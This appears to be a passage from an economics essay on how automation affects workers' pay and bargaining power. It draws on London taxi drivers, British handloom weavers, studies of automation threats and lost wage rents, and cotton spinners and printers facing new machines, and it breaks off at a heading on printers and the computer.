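London's taxi drivers are such people. To get a licence they have to pass the Knowledge, a test of the city's streets that dates from 1865. They must memorize thousands of streets, according to CBS News' *Robotaxis are on the road to London* (2026). In 2020 the average candidate took more than five years to qualify. By late 2025 the average had fallen to three years, according to GB News' *Sadiq Khan urged to protect London's black cabs*, after the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), tried to streamline the process.

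Satellite navigation seems to have removed the kind of expert task that Autor and Thompson describe. Anyone with a driving licence and a cheap device can now find an address in an unfamiliar city. But two other things also affected who could compete with taxi drivers.

One is the licensing system, which TfL's *Taxi and private hire action plan 2025* (2025) sets out. Taxis can pick up passengers at taxi ranks or when hailed in the street, and TfL regulates their fares. Private hire (minicab) drivers don't need to pass the Knowledge, but their passengers have to book through an operator, which sets the fare. The other is the ride-hailing app. Uber launched in London in 2012.

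TfL's *Licensing information* (2025) gives the number of licensed drivers for each year:

| Year | Taxi drivers | Private hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 24,914 | 59,191 |
| 2013/14 | 25,538 | 65,656 |
| 2016/17 | 24,487 | 117,712 |
| 2024/25 | 16,676 | 106,468 |

Navigation devices alone did not open up the trade. They were already common in the late 2000s, but the number of private hire drivers grew by only about 5 percent a year between 2008/09 and 2012/13. After Uber arrived, it rose by 79 percent in the three years to 2016/17. The app brought in tens of thousands of new drivers, though navigation probably made this possible, because an app is not much use to a driver who can't find the passenger.

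The app also weakened the taxi drivers' legal advantage. *Assessing the Impact of Digital Innovations in the London Transportation Network* (Wood, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes how Uber's customers could connect directly with drivers and see which cars were available before leaving the building. The exclusive right to pick up passengers who hail a cab on the street is worth less when people can get a minicab almost as quickly by phone.

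Satellite navigation made taxi driving easier, but London law still required taxi drivers to pass the Knowledge. In Autor and Thompson's model, newcomers enter the occupation that has become easier. In London the law kept them out, so they went into private hire instead. The number of taxi drivers fell by only 4 percent while private hire grew by 79 percent, and most of the decline in taxi drivers came later. By May 2026, 15,938 remained, according to TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026). Few people were training to replace those who retired. Londonist's *More Taxi Drivers Are Taking The Knowledge Again* (2025) puts applications for the Knowledge at 444 in 2016 and 174 in 2021, though GB News reports a recovery to 742 by the end of November 2025.

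Ireland has also kept its test for would-be taxi drivers, which covers their knowledge of the area and the industry. *Very high failure rate in taxi driver entry tests* (Foxe, 2026) reports that candidates failed more than 8,100 of nearly 11,800 tests in 2025. So a government can keep a trade hard to enter after technology has made the work easier. But drivers can sometimes get around such barriers. The Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026) explains that English drivers may get their licence from one authority and work mainly in another's area. In April 2026 Wolverhampton had licensed 37,967 private hire vehicles, about 13 percent of all those in England, according to TaxiPoint's *Wolverhampton PHV explosion laid bare in fresh DfT taxi stats* (2026).

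TfL's licence counts don't include earnings, and the better evidence on pay is American. In *Drivers of Disruption?*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) used Uber's staggered arrival in American cities between 2009 and 2015 to estimate its effects on taxi drivers. Waged drivers' hourly earnings fell by up to 10 percent relative to cities without Uber. Self-employed drivers' hourly earnings rose by up to 10 percent, even though self-employment in the trade grew by half, according to the Oxford Martin School's (2017) summary of the study. Both groups also worked more hours.

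Drivers could use satellite navigation in all of these cities, so the comparison measures the effect of the app. The results don't fit well with the idea that newcomers simply lower everyone's pay. The app may have reduced the time self-employed drivers spent looking for passengers while taking customers from conventional taxi firms.

London's taxi drivers probably didn't lose much bargaining power in the strict sense. Most work for themselves, so they have no employer to bargain with. Their regulated fare doesn't drop when a minicab company cuts its prices, but they earn less if they get fewer passengers. They seem instead to have lost the market value of their qualification.

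Part of that value compensated drivers for their training. Newsweek argues that London needed high fares because nobody would otherwise have studied for years. Suppose a trainee gives up £20,000 a year for three years and then drives for 20 years, earning £5,000 a year more than a minicab driver. The training cost £60,000, so £3,000 of the yearly premium pays that back (ignoring interest), and the other £2,000 is a reward for being in a trade that few people can enter. If the premium disappears after five years, the driver has recovered £25,000 and can never get back the other £35,000. People who haven't started training can do something else. The number of taxi drivers may have fallen so slowly because those who had already qualified had little reason to leave, even though few others wanted to start training.

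Khan's *Shifting Sands* (2024), a study of 20 people in the British taxi trade, found that taxi drivers had also lost some of the self-worth they drew from being professionals. Private hire drivers who worked for Uber struggled instead to make a profit when an algorithm set their pay. Unlike taxi drivers, they depend on a company for their terms, so it makes more sense to ask about their bargaining power.

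A driverless car would automate driving as well as navigation. Wayve, Waymo and Baidu were running supervised trials in London in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *15,000 Black Cabs, 105,000 Drivers* (2026). If these cars succeeded, taxi drivers could no longer fall back on minicab driving.

### Handloom weavers

British handloom weavers lost far more than taxi drivers have, and the usual explanation is the power loom. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that a boom came first. In the 1780s the supply of yarn increased, and people had to weave it by hand, so handloom weaving expanded. By the 1790s weavers were earning so much that the period became known as their golden age.

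Those earnings made replacing the weavers more profitable. For example, an early power loom might save half of a weaver's labor but cost an extra 7 shillings a week to run. If weavers earn 10 shillings a week, the loom saves 5 shillings and isn't worth using. If they earn 20, it saves 10 and pays for itself. Allen argues that high pay allowed inventors to commercialize a fairly inefficient power loom, which was cheaper to develop than an efficient one. The power loom then reduced the value of the weavers' skill and left many of them poor.

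Unlike the inventory clerks' work, handloom weaving never became easier. Factories made cloth in another way, with workers who needed less skill, and the handloom weavers had to accept a competitive price. As in London, the new competitors came from outside the occupation.

The power loom alone does not easily explain why handloom weavers' pay fell when it did. By the usual rough estimates, a cotton handloom weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 and less than 10 by 1820. Britain had well over 200,000 handloom weavers, but only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. Even if each power loom did the work of three weavers, the machines would have replaced around 3 percent of the weavers' labor in 1813 and less than a fifth in 1820. Britain had about 100,000 power looms by 1833, but most of the fall in pay had happened by then.

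Crowding probably explains more of the early fall in pay. Plain cotton weaving was quick to learn, and a family could do it at home, so the high earnings of the golden age attracted many people. The number of handloom weavers kept growing after pay began to fall. As with the inventory clerks, more workers at lower pay suggests that the supply of workers had increased. But the job had not been deskilled; it had always been easy to enter, and Babbage expected wages to fall in such jobs.

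Weak demand also helps to explain some of the worst years. The wars with France disrupted trade, and the peace of 1815 brought a slump, along with discharged soldiers who needed work. However, weak demand should have driven people out of weaving, and pay did not return to its old level when the cotton industry grew again in the 1820s. By then the power loom was a much better explanation. Crowding could explain why weavers were poor, but not why their occupation had nearly disappeared by the middle of the century. So Allen's account of the weavers' decline fits the years after 1820 much better than the years before.

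The weavers probably had some bargaining power during the boom, because a merchant with yarn and nobody else to weave it would lose money if a weaver turned down the work. Once there were plenty of weavers, the merchant could give the yarn to somebody else. In 1808, when there were hardly any power looms, weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and Parliament refused. They would have had little need for a law if they could still have defended their rates by turning down work.

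Merchants' profit margins would be a better test of whether the weavers lost leverage as well as market value. They lost leverage if merchants kept a growing share of what the cloth sold for, but not if the price of weaving fell only as far as competition forced down the price of cloth. Many merchants were competing to sell cloth, so customers probably got most of the benefit of cheaper weaving, and the weavers' pay probably fell mainly because many other people could do the work.

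## The threat of replacement and the targeting of well-paid jobs

The inventory clerks and the weavers lost pay mainly because more people could do their work. A machine can also lower pay when no one else is competing for the job, because it changes what happens if the worker and the employer fail to agree. Sometimes pay falls even though the employer never buys the machine. In other cases, the employer buys it because the worker was earning more than they could get elsewhere. Neither effect requires the job to become easier.

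### A machine that nobody buys

The worker in the earlier example produces output worth 100 and could get 40 elsewhere. The employer's fallback is 20, so an even split of the surplus gives a wage of 60. If a machine that could produce the same output for 65 comes on the market, the employer's fallback rises to 35. The surplus from agreeing shrinks to 100 − 35 − 40 = 25, and the wage falls to 52.5. The employer then keeps 47.5, which is more than it would keep with the machine, so it does not buy the machine.

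| Cost of the machine | Employer's fallback | Wage | Does the employer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 20 | 60 | No |
| 65 | 35 | 52.5 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | No |
| 35 | 65 | – | Yes |

A replacement threat is an employer's credible option to automate a job, whether or not the employer uses it. A machine priced at 85 is too expensive to affect the worker's wage. Between 80 and 40, each drop of 10 in the machine's price lowers the wage by 5, although the worker keeps the job. Below 40, the employer buys the machine and the worker has to take a job elsewhere.

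The threat can only take away rent, the part of the wage above 40, because a worker paid less than 40 would leave. If workers get only a tenth of the surplus, as Jäger and colleagues estimate, the wage starts at 44 and the threat can lower it by at most 4. The threat also has to be credible. A machine that takes two years to install gives an employer little leverage over workers who might walk out tomorrow.

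### A model of the American labor market

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) builds this idea into a model of the whole American labor market. Leduc and Liu explained an earlier version of the model in plain language in the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019).

In the model, a firm with an open position has to advertise and interview, and job seekers have to look for openings. This takes both sides time and money, so when a firm and a suitable worker meet, they have a surplus to bargain over. If the firm doesn't find anyone, it can give the position to a robot. An unfilled position is therefore worth more to a firm when automation is profitable, so the firm has less reason to pay a worker well to fill it.

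In this model, the threat of automation holds down pay but doesn't cause mass unemployment. Firms create more positions because they know that a robot can fill one if they can't find a worker. The effect on pay is worst in good times, because automating is most profitable just when low unemployment would normally help workers ask for more. Leduc and Liu use this to explain why American wages grew so slowly in the 2010s even after unemployment had fallen a long way.

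To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted the model to quarterly figures for unemployment, vacancies, wage growth and productivity growth from 1985 to 2018. The labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 56 percent in 2018. When they reran the model with automation held at its long-run average, the labor share ended at 59.5 percent. By this estimate, automation caused about half of the fall. This estimate includes the effect of robots that firms did install, so the part due to threats alone is presumably smaller.

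Leduc and Liu also inferred the amount of automation indirectly, by fitting their model to four data series, none of which measures robots. They did not observe employers threatening to replace workers with robots. If pay lagged behind productivity because unions had weakened, the gap could easily show up as automation in a model without unions. A good fit therefore shows that the threat could have held wages down, but other causes could have produced the same figures.

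The San Francisco Fed article cites two other studies in support of the model. One, which covered 28 industries in 18 countries, found that automation lowered the labor share without lowering employment. The other found that American factories with more automation had larger productivity gains and larger falls in their labor shares. Both findings fit the model, but they concern machines that firms bought, so they don't isolate the effect of the threat of replacement.

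### Looking for the threat in Germany

*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) looks for more direct evidence in German manufacturing. It measures employer power by the wage markdown, the revenue one more worker would bring in divided by that worker's wage. A markdown of 1 means workers get everything they add. The average plant between 1997 and 2018 had a markdown of 1.27, so its workers got about 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in.

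Threats of replacement rarely leave a record, so Byambasuren used robot exposure as a proxy. A district's exposure is the number of new car-industry robots per 1,000 workers it would probably have received, given how many of its people worked in that industry. Only about 7 percent of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so most plants in an exposed district had none but might have been able to buy them.

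German carmakers may install robots for reasons that also affect wages, such as booming sales. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of those other factors, Byambasuren predicted German exposure to robots from the spread of car-industry robots in six other European countries. Sales in Saxony shouldn't affect how many robots Spanish factories install, but better and cheaper robots should affect installations in both Germany and Spain.

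Across all workers and districts, the estimated effect of robots on employer power was almost exactly zero. It was clearly positive only for routine workers in East German districts where union coverage was below the national median. For them, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by 0.05. If those workers started at the national average for routine workers, their share of an extra euro would have fallen from about 77 cents to 75. In districts with more union coverage, the effect on routine workers was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

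East Germany is a plausible place to find such an effect. It has fewer and smaller employers, and people who grew up there are reluctant to move west, so workers have worse outside options. Because most of the large car plants are in the west, Byambasuren infers that robots in the east are more often possible than actually in use.

Still, this is thin evidence. The study divides workers into twelve groups by three types of work, two regions and two levels of union coverage. If robots had no effect on anyone, twelve independent tests would still have a nearly even chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level. However, the group that stood out is the one for which the theory most clearly predicts an effect. Other reasonable calculations give effects from about 0.02 to 0.11, and when Byambasuren added robots from other industries, the result was no longer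 significant under the stricter of two tests.

The study also found no significant effect on those workers' wages. A markdown can rise because pay falls or because workers produce more for the same pay, and the simple threat story predicts a fall in pay. Wages may have fallen too little to detect, or robots may have made some routine workers more productive while their employers kept the gain, as in the earlier example where a machine raised output but the worker still earned 60.

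### Threats, unions and American pay

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) studies pay directly, using a large American household survey and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. It reports that the possibility of automation lowers wages even where nobody has adopted the technology, and that experience brings smaller raises in threatened occupations. This fits the theory, since long experience usually makes a worker expensive to replace but matters less when a machine can do the job.

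However, jobs that are easy to automate differ from other jobs in many ways. For example, they may also be easier to move abroad. An index of automatability also can't show whether any employer considered buying a machine.

Arnoud found that the threat cost workers more where unions were stronger, whereas Byambasuren found a clear effect only where unions were weak. Both results could be right. Unions win higher pay, which gives workers more rent to lose, but they may also be able to stop an employer from carrying out the threat. German workers have some protection of that kind. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) finds that when German plants install robots, existing employees are less likely to lose or leave their jobs if the plant has a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. American unions have usually had more influence over pay than over which machines a company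 buys. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies also measured different outcomes.

The threat of replacement can even raise pay. Byambasuren cites research by Cavounidis and colleagues on early-1900s American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. When motor trucks appeared, young people avoided the occupation because it seemed to have no future. Employers had to pay those who did enter more to compensate for the risk. Older teamsters already had the skill and had less to gain from retraining. So a machine that deters newcomers can, for a while, make the remaining workers harder to replace.

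### Why well-paid jobs attract machines

The threat of replacement lowers pay without eliminating jobs only if employers can cut pay. Often they can't, because a union contract may set one rate for everybody or a licensing rule may keep cheaper workers out. Buying the machine is then the only way left to reduce labor costs.

Suppose a worker earns 30 in a job that a machine could do for 25, and could earn and produce only 20 elsewhere. If the firm buys the machine, the firm gains 5 and the worker loses 10. Total output, after subtracting the cost of the machine, falls by 5, because the machine costs 25 and the worker it replaces produces only 20 in the next job.

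The decision makes sense for the firm, which compares the machine's cost with the wage of 30. For society, the right comparison is with the 20 that the worker could produce elsewhere. If the machine cost 15, buying it would raise total output by 5, though the worker would still lose 10. If the worker had been earning 20, the firm would not have bought a machine that costs 25.

If the worker could offer to stay for 24, the firm would accept. The worker would lose 6 instead of 10, and the firm wouldn't waste money on the machine. So the two mechanisms are partly alternatives. A cheap enough machine mostly lowers wages where pay is flexible and mostly eliminates jobs where pay is rigid.

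Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, developed the rigid case into a model of the American economy. Each group of similar workers has a base wage, which is what they earn in jobs without any rent. Other tasks pay a fixed multiple of it, such as 1.5 times the base wage. Where a machine exists that can do a task, a firm automates the task if

**base wage × rent multiple ÷ output per worker > machine's cost per unit of output**

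A higher rent multiple makes this more likely, so firms would buy more of the machines that replace high-rent workers even if inventors developed machines for high-rent and low-rent tasks equally often. Inventors haven't always been neutral, since some developed machines in response to strikes.

The model predicts that within each group automation affects, the largest losses will come somewhat below the top of the pay range. Among men in their thirties who didn't finish high school, for example, the lowest-paid earn no rents, so their pay falls only if the base wage falls. Those higher up can lose their rents as well, though the very best-paid may keep theirs if no machine can do their work. The more common view is that new technology increases inequality within groups as well as between them.

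### Rents in the American data

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They compared each group's pay in the 1980 census with its pay in surveys from 2015 to 2017.

The study had to estimate which tasks machines had taken over because nobody had recorded this. For 49 industries, it calculated how much of the fall in the labor share was associated with the spread of robots, specialized machinery and specialized software. Together, these technologies explained about half of the differences between industries in how much the labor share fell. The study then divided each industry's automation-related loss among the groups that had done its routine work in 1980. By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks to machines,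 while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

A group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another had about 19 percent lower average pay growth, after adjustments for education, sex and how its members' industries fared. As predicted, pay fell by similar amounts across the lower levels of an affected group, most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and less at the very top. The economists treated the roughly 15 percent fall at the 30th percentile as the fall in the base wage, and the remaining 4 percent or so as lost rent.

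This implies that the automated jobs had paid 37 percent more than the group's average job once differences in skill are set aside. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked the figure by asking whether automation had moved people out of high-rent jobs, and used several signs of a high rent:

| Sign that a job pays a rent | Estimated extra pay in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| The industry and occupation pay similar people more | 39% |
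| People who lose the job earn less in their next one | 20% |
| People seldom quit for another job | 28% |
| People seldom quit into unemployment | 45% |

Their central estimate is 35 percent.

The first method, based on the pattern of pay losses, should count all lost rents, including those of people who kept their jobs but took a pay cut. The checks in the table count only rents lost because people moved to different kinds of jobs. The two give broadly similar answers, so most of the lost rent probably came from jobs that workers lost, and less from threats against those who stayed. But the estimates vary too much to rule out a sizeable role for threats.

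Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated the effect on the whole economy, allowing for the way displaced workers compete for other jobs and so pass some of their losses on. They estimate that workers in the affected groups bear only about 40 percent of the fall in demand for their labor, and other groups bear the rest. Lost rents don't spread this way. A machinist who moves to a warehouse may lower wages there, but only the machinist loses the premium the old job paid.

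Automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in pay inequality between the groups from 1980 to 2016. Lost rents make up 10 of those 52 percentage points, or about a fifth of automation's contribution. (Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, mistakenly describes this as a fifth of the whole rise in inequality.) The loss of rents matters most for people without college degrees. Automation lowered the real pay of men without degrees by 8 percent and that of women without degrees by 2 percent. Without the loss of rents, the men's pay would have fallen by about 2 percent and the women's would have risen by about 2 percent.

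Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that lost rents offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. The reasoning is the same as in the example with the machine that costs 25. Suppose a group's average job pays 100 and an automated job paid 135. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines do the work 30 percent more cheaply, which saves about 40. But the worker moves from a job where they produced 135 to one where they produce 100, so the economy loses 35, or nearly 90 percent of the saving. If the automated job had paid only 120, the saving would be 36 and the loss 20, or a little under 60 percent. If it had paid 150, the loss would exceed the saving, and automation would have made the economy less productive while still reducing costs, which Acemoglu told Dizikes can happen.

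This arithmetic depends heavily on the assumed saving of 30 percent. The economists took that figure from industrial robots and applied it to software and every other kind of automation because they had no better estimate. If automation had saved 50 percent on average, lost rents would have offset only about half of the gains. The finding that automation eliminated high-rent jobs is better supported than the estimate of the country's lost productivity.

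### Were they really rents?

High pay may reflect something other than leverage. Employers who can't watch everybody sometimes pay more than they need to, which economists call an efficiency wage. A night guard who earns 30 and could get only 20 elsewhere has a good reason to stay awake, because he would lose 10 if he were fired for sleeping.

Acemoglu and Restrepo count this extra 10 as a rent. That is right for measuring productivity, because the guard would still produce only 20 in another job, but it makes their results weaker evidence about bargaining power. The employer chose to pay the extra 10 rather than conceding it in a negotiation, and an alarm system that needs no supervision removes the reason to pay it. Part of the loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo measured may therefore have little to do with bargaining power.

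Extra pay can also compensate people for hard or unpleasant work. If a foundry worker earns 30 because the heat is miserable, and an office job at 20 is equally attractive overall, the worker loses nothing by switching, and buying the machine is a good idea for the foundry. To allow for this, the two economists used a 1977 survey in which workers described their hours, comfort, autonomy and other conditions. Removing the part of pay associated with these conditions lowered their first estimate from 37 to 28 percent.

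The survey allowed comparisons only between whole industries, so it wouldn't show that one job in a foundry is far worse than the others. But workers in the jobs that machines eliminated rarely quit, which suggests they thought their high pay more than made up for the drawbacks. If it had only made up for them, workers shouldn't have been especially reluctant to leave.

The pay gaps also don't simply reflect more capable people working in better-paid industries. The comparison of pay before and after a job loss follows the same people, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the drop. It gives the lowest estimate, 20 percent, on which the lower end of the 60 to 90 percent range is based.

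### Unions, imports and powerful employers

Shrinking unions or competition from imports could also have removed the rents of the groups Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. Many of the people who did routine factory work in 1980 belonged to unions that later shrank, and many worked in industries that later faced import competition. The analysis adjusts for the share of each group that worked in manufacturing, which should account for some of this. But unions and imports affected some factories much more than others, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave the effects of trade and outsourcing on rents to future research.

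Earlier estimates they cite suggest why this matters. Bound and Johnson found that the loss of rents from all causes explained 10 to 20 percent of the changes in pay between groups from 1979 to 1988. Borjas and Ramey found that workers also lost rents to trade, and that these losses explained 15 to 33 percent of trade's effect on the pay gap between college graduates and others. If trade was destroying rents in the same decades and often in the same industries, the estimate for automation may include some of trade's effect.

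The evidence about unions is similar. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD paper, finds that collective bargaining matters more for pay in highly routine occupations than in others, and that those occupations lose coverage faster when it declines nationally. In the United States, pay in these occupations fell behind pay in low-wage occupations, but the paper estimates that it might have kept pace until 2015 if union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level. So union decline could account for much of a pattern that appears to be caused by automation.

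Employer concentration can also cause automation. Suppose a town's only factory employs ten people at 20 each and has to offer 22 to attract an eleventh. If it must then pay everyone 22, the new worker costs it 22 plus ten raises of 2, or 42. A machine that costs 35 is cheaper for the factory, although the new worker would have accepted 22. *Monopsony and Automation* (2023) argues on these grounds that employers with power over wages have a stronger incentive to automate than employers who have to pay the going rate. Workers in that town earn no rents, so automation doesn't prove that workers had much leverage beforehand.

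Concentration is less likely to explain the change since 1980. *Declining worker power and American economic performance* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) found little evidence that American labor markets had become more concentrated.

### Technology or policy

Some economists think technology has had little to do with weak pay growth. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, acknowledges that wages have grown too slowly for decades but doesn't expect AI to directly threaten wages or employment. It thinks AI could raise living standards, provided governments restore the balance of power between workers and employers.

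Stansbury and Summers give the most detailed case for blaming policy. In replies to questions about their research, they point out that countries with arguably similar exposure to technology and trade had very different trends in union membership. Within American manufacturing, the industries where pay premiums fell most were not those where import competition grew most. Some of the legal changes they blame had little to do with machines, such as the spread of state "right-to-work" laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees.

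This is good evidence that policy mattered, but weaker evidence that technology didn't. The comparison of import competition does not cover machines. The comparison between countries is relevant to them, but it measures union membership, and a threat of replacement can lower pay without any worker leaving the union. Stansbury and Summers accept that technology and globalization affected workers' power by changing employers' outside options, but argue that a large part of the decline had other causes.

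Several facts fit both explanations. People without college degrees lost the most rent, which Stansbury and Summers attribute to faster union decline and a shrinking pay premium at large firms, but those workers also did more of the routine work that machines took over. Stansbury and Summers argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that workers' loss of power explains both why the labor share fell and why unemployment could stay low without pushing up inflation. But Leduc and Liu's threat of automation would also hold wages down when unemployment is low. National averages are unlikely to show which explanation is right.

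It may also be a mistake to divide the fall in workers' share of income into separate contributions from each cause. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) argue in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* that technology, globalization and market concentration all reduce that share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power, which they measure by the cost to a worker of losing a job. On this view, automation harms workers more in countries where people who are laid off have little to fall back on.

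Machines and policy can combine to lower pay. Suppose the worker who earns 30 owes 10 of it to a union. If a new law breaks the union, pay drops to 20, and the firm has no reason to buy a machine that costs 25. If the union survives and holds the wage at 30, the firm buys the machine, and the worker ends up earning 20 anyway. Neither the machine nor the law is the only cause of the loss, because the machine threatens the job only while the union keeps pay high.

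Data on individual firms could separate some of these cases. If the threat of automation lowers pay, pay should fall at firms that could profitably automate but haven't yet, and it should fall most where workers had rents to lose and no way to block automation. If firms target well-paid jobs, those that pay high rents should automate sooner than those that pay similar workers less. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that high-rent industries did automate more, but firms within an industry can differ in the rents they pay.

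Stronger unions can restore workers' rents, but unless they also have a say over automation, they give employers more reason to buy machines. The OECD paper found some sign of this, with estimates suggesting that higher relative pay in automatable occupations may increasingly lead to fewer jobs in them.

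## Spinners, printers and machinists facing new machines

High union pay may give an employer a reason to buy machines, but somebody usually has to run them. If union members get that job, they may keep their leverage even though the machine now does the part of the work that took longest to learn. Cotton spinners, printers and machinists were all well organized when such machines arrived. Printers faced them twice, with very different results.

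| Machine | Skill it took over | Who ran it | Could a strike still stop output? | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acting mule, Britain, from the 1830s | Winding yarn by hand | Mostly male spinners, as before | Yes | Fell at first, then recovered |
| Linotype, United States, from the 1890s | Picking out and placing metal letters | Union printers | Yes | Rose per hour |
| Computer typesetting, New York, 1970s | Typing and spacing out each line | Increasingly other staff | Not by 1974 | Existing printers kept their jobs |
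| Numerical control, United States, from the 1970s | Guiding a cutting tool | Machinists or less-skilled operators, with programmers | Varied by plant | Poorly measured |

### The self-acting mule

A spinning mule drew out and twisted hundreds of cotton threads at once. Its spindles sat on a long carriage that rolled out about five feet to stretch the yarn, then rolled back to wind it onto the spindles. By the 1820s an engine could drive the outward run, but the spinner still pushed the carriage back himself while controlling the speed of the spindles and the tension of the threads. This took years to learn, and a strike by the few men who could do it would stop a mill.

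Mill owners who faced such a strike asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that did the winding automatically. He patented the self-acting mule in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who promoted the factory system, wrote in 1835 that it would "restore order among the industrious classes". In 1982 the historian Tine Bruland used the mule as one of three examples of industrial conflict leading to an invention.

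At first the self-acting mule had roughly the effect the owners wanted. Jobs on it paid less, and pay also fell for spinners who still worked the old mules, as one would expect if employers could now credibly threaten to replace them. But the spinners recovered, and by the late nineteenth century the minders who ran these machines had one of the strongest unions in Britain. When employers demanded a 5 percent pay cut in 1892, the union refused, and the employers locked the spinners out. The lockout was very expensive for the employers, and after 20 weeks the two sides settled on a cut of just under 3 percent.

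### Why the minders kept their position

The economic historian William Lazonick offered an explanation in 1979. A minder usually ran a pair of mules with two assistants, a "big piecer" and a "little piecer", who joined broken threads and cleaned the machine. The mill paid the minder for the yarn he produced, and he paid his piecers a fixed wage out of that money, so he earned more if they worked harder. The minder therefore supervised the piecers as well as operating the machine, and the mill did not have to pay a foreman.

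Owners could have put the big piecer in charge instead. He had often worked beside a minder for years and knew how to run the mules. But an owner who did this would have risked a strike while his competitors kept selling yarn, and he would still have needed somebody to supervise the work. Lazonick (1981), in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, notes that some employers and piecers tried and failed to break up the system.

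Lazonick compares spinners in Massachusetts with minders and big piecers in Oldham, a cotton town near Manchester, in 1891 and 1897. His figures imply that a minder earned about twice as much as his big piecer. Some of that gap may have been a delayed reward, since piecers accepted low pay in the hope of becoming minders. But if big piecers could do the minder's job, scarce skill can't explain the whole gap.

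Mary Freifeld disputed Lazonick's account in 1986, arguing that the self-acting mule was never fully automatic and that minders needed considerable skill to keep it adjusted. If she was right, the minders lost less skill than the usual story suggests, and they are a weaker example of organization making up for deskilling. The two accounts are partly compatible, because minders may have had necessary skills that were not scarce, since their piecers also learned them on the job.

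The union and the employers agreed on wage lists, which set a price for each kind of spinning. Procter and Toms point out that the lists also benefited employers by protecting mills from damaging price wars and from workers collectively slowing down. An employer could get around a list by buying worse cotton. Its threads broke more often, so the minder did more work for the same amount of yarn. The spinners' union reported that most of its disputes in 1888 concerned this kind of "bad work", whereas a few years earlier most had concerned old machinery. An agreed price gave the minders only partial control over how hard they had to work for their pay.

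Historians also disagree about why the minders' jobs lasted so long. Another machine, the ring frame, spun yarn continuously and needed no minder. New England mills adopted it fairly quickly, but *The Decline of the British Cotton Industry* notes that Britain was still using mules in the 1960s, long after almost every other country had given them up. One explanation is that the union and the wage lists held back new technology. Timothy Leunig argues in *New Answers To Old Questions* that demand mattered more, because Lancashire produced much more fine yarn than other places and mules spun it better.

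If Leunig is right, the minders' union could protect its members for so long partly because customers wanted something that the competing machine didn't make well. The New England spinners had no such protection. Although they earned 32 to 44 percent more than Oldham's minders, theirs doesn't seem to be another case of employers targeting well-paid jobs. Lazonick calculates that rings saved labor costs in both countries, and that differences in the saving explain very little of why New England switched sooner.

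### Printers and the Linotype

In 1887 a compositor still set type much as printers had in the sixteenth century, by picking metal letters out of a case one at a time. A Linotype operator typed on a keyboard instead, and the machine cast each line as a single piece of metal. An operator could set about four times as much text in an hour as a hand compositor.

Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimated how many jobs the Linotype could have eliminated. The United States and Canada had about 7,500 Linotypes at the start of 1904. If each did the work of four compositors, together they replaced the work of 30,000. Many machines ran for more than one shift, which raises the figure to 45,000. But operators worked about eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten, which lowers it to 36,000.

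The actual losses were much smaller. In 15 New York printing offices that Barnett cites, employers had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895, and the number of printers had fallen from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. After 1897 the growth in printing more than made up for the labor the machines saved. The printers were lucky that publishers competed by making their newspapers longer, which meant more type to set. If publishers had only sold more copies, the extra work would have gone to the people who ran the presses.

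The International Typographical Union (ITU) hardly resisted the machine. From 1889 it required employers to use trained printers as operators. Local unions accepted lower pay for printers who were still learning, and several bought or rented machines for their members to practice on. The main losers were older compositors who couldn't type fast enough.

Printers who learned the Linotype earned more per hour. In the ten largest American cities, a hand compositor who set 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's unit of type) earned about 40 cents an hour on day work in 1891, while a Linotype operator earned about 51 cents in 1904. The minimum daily wage hardly changed because the working day had become shorter, but many operators earned more than the minimum. Operators also said that the faster work was more exhausting.

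Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, attributed the printers' success to their union. One of the federation's organizers said typists would have been running the machines if the union hadn't stopped it. Barnett doubted that the union was the reason, because non-union employers and employers in other countries also hired printers as operators. Several American companies had tried unskilled operators and given up. A Linotype cost nearly as much to run slowly as quickly, so it made sense to pay for a good operator, and almost everything a compositor knew was still useful except the positions of the letters in the type case.

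This is good evidence that the printers' skill mattered, but it doesn't show that the union was unimportant. The union had helped thousands of printers learn the machine before anyone else could. Non-union employers may have hired printers partly because the printers already knew how to use it.

Barnett's other cases show how little a union could do when a machine could be run without its members' skill. Glass bottle blowers had a strong union too. But the Owens bottle machine, introduced in the early 1900s, ran at its own speed no matter who tended it, and its later versions produced as much per worker as 18 hand blowers. Between 1907 and 1924, the combined number of hand blowers and workers on older, semi-automatic machines fell from nearly 10,000 to about 1,500. The pay of those who remained rose very little, while most American workers' pay more than doubled.

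### Printers and the computer

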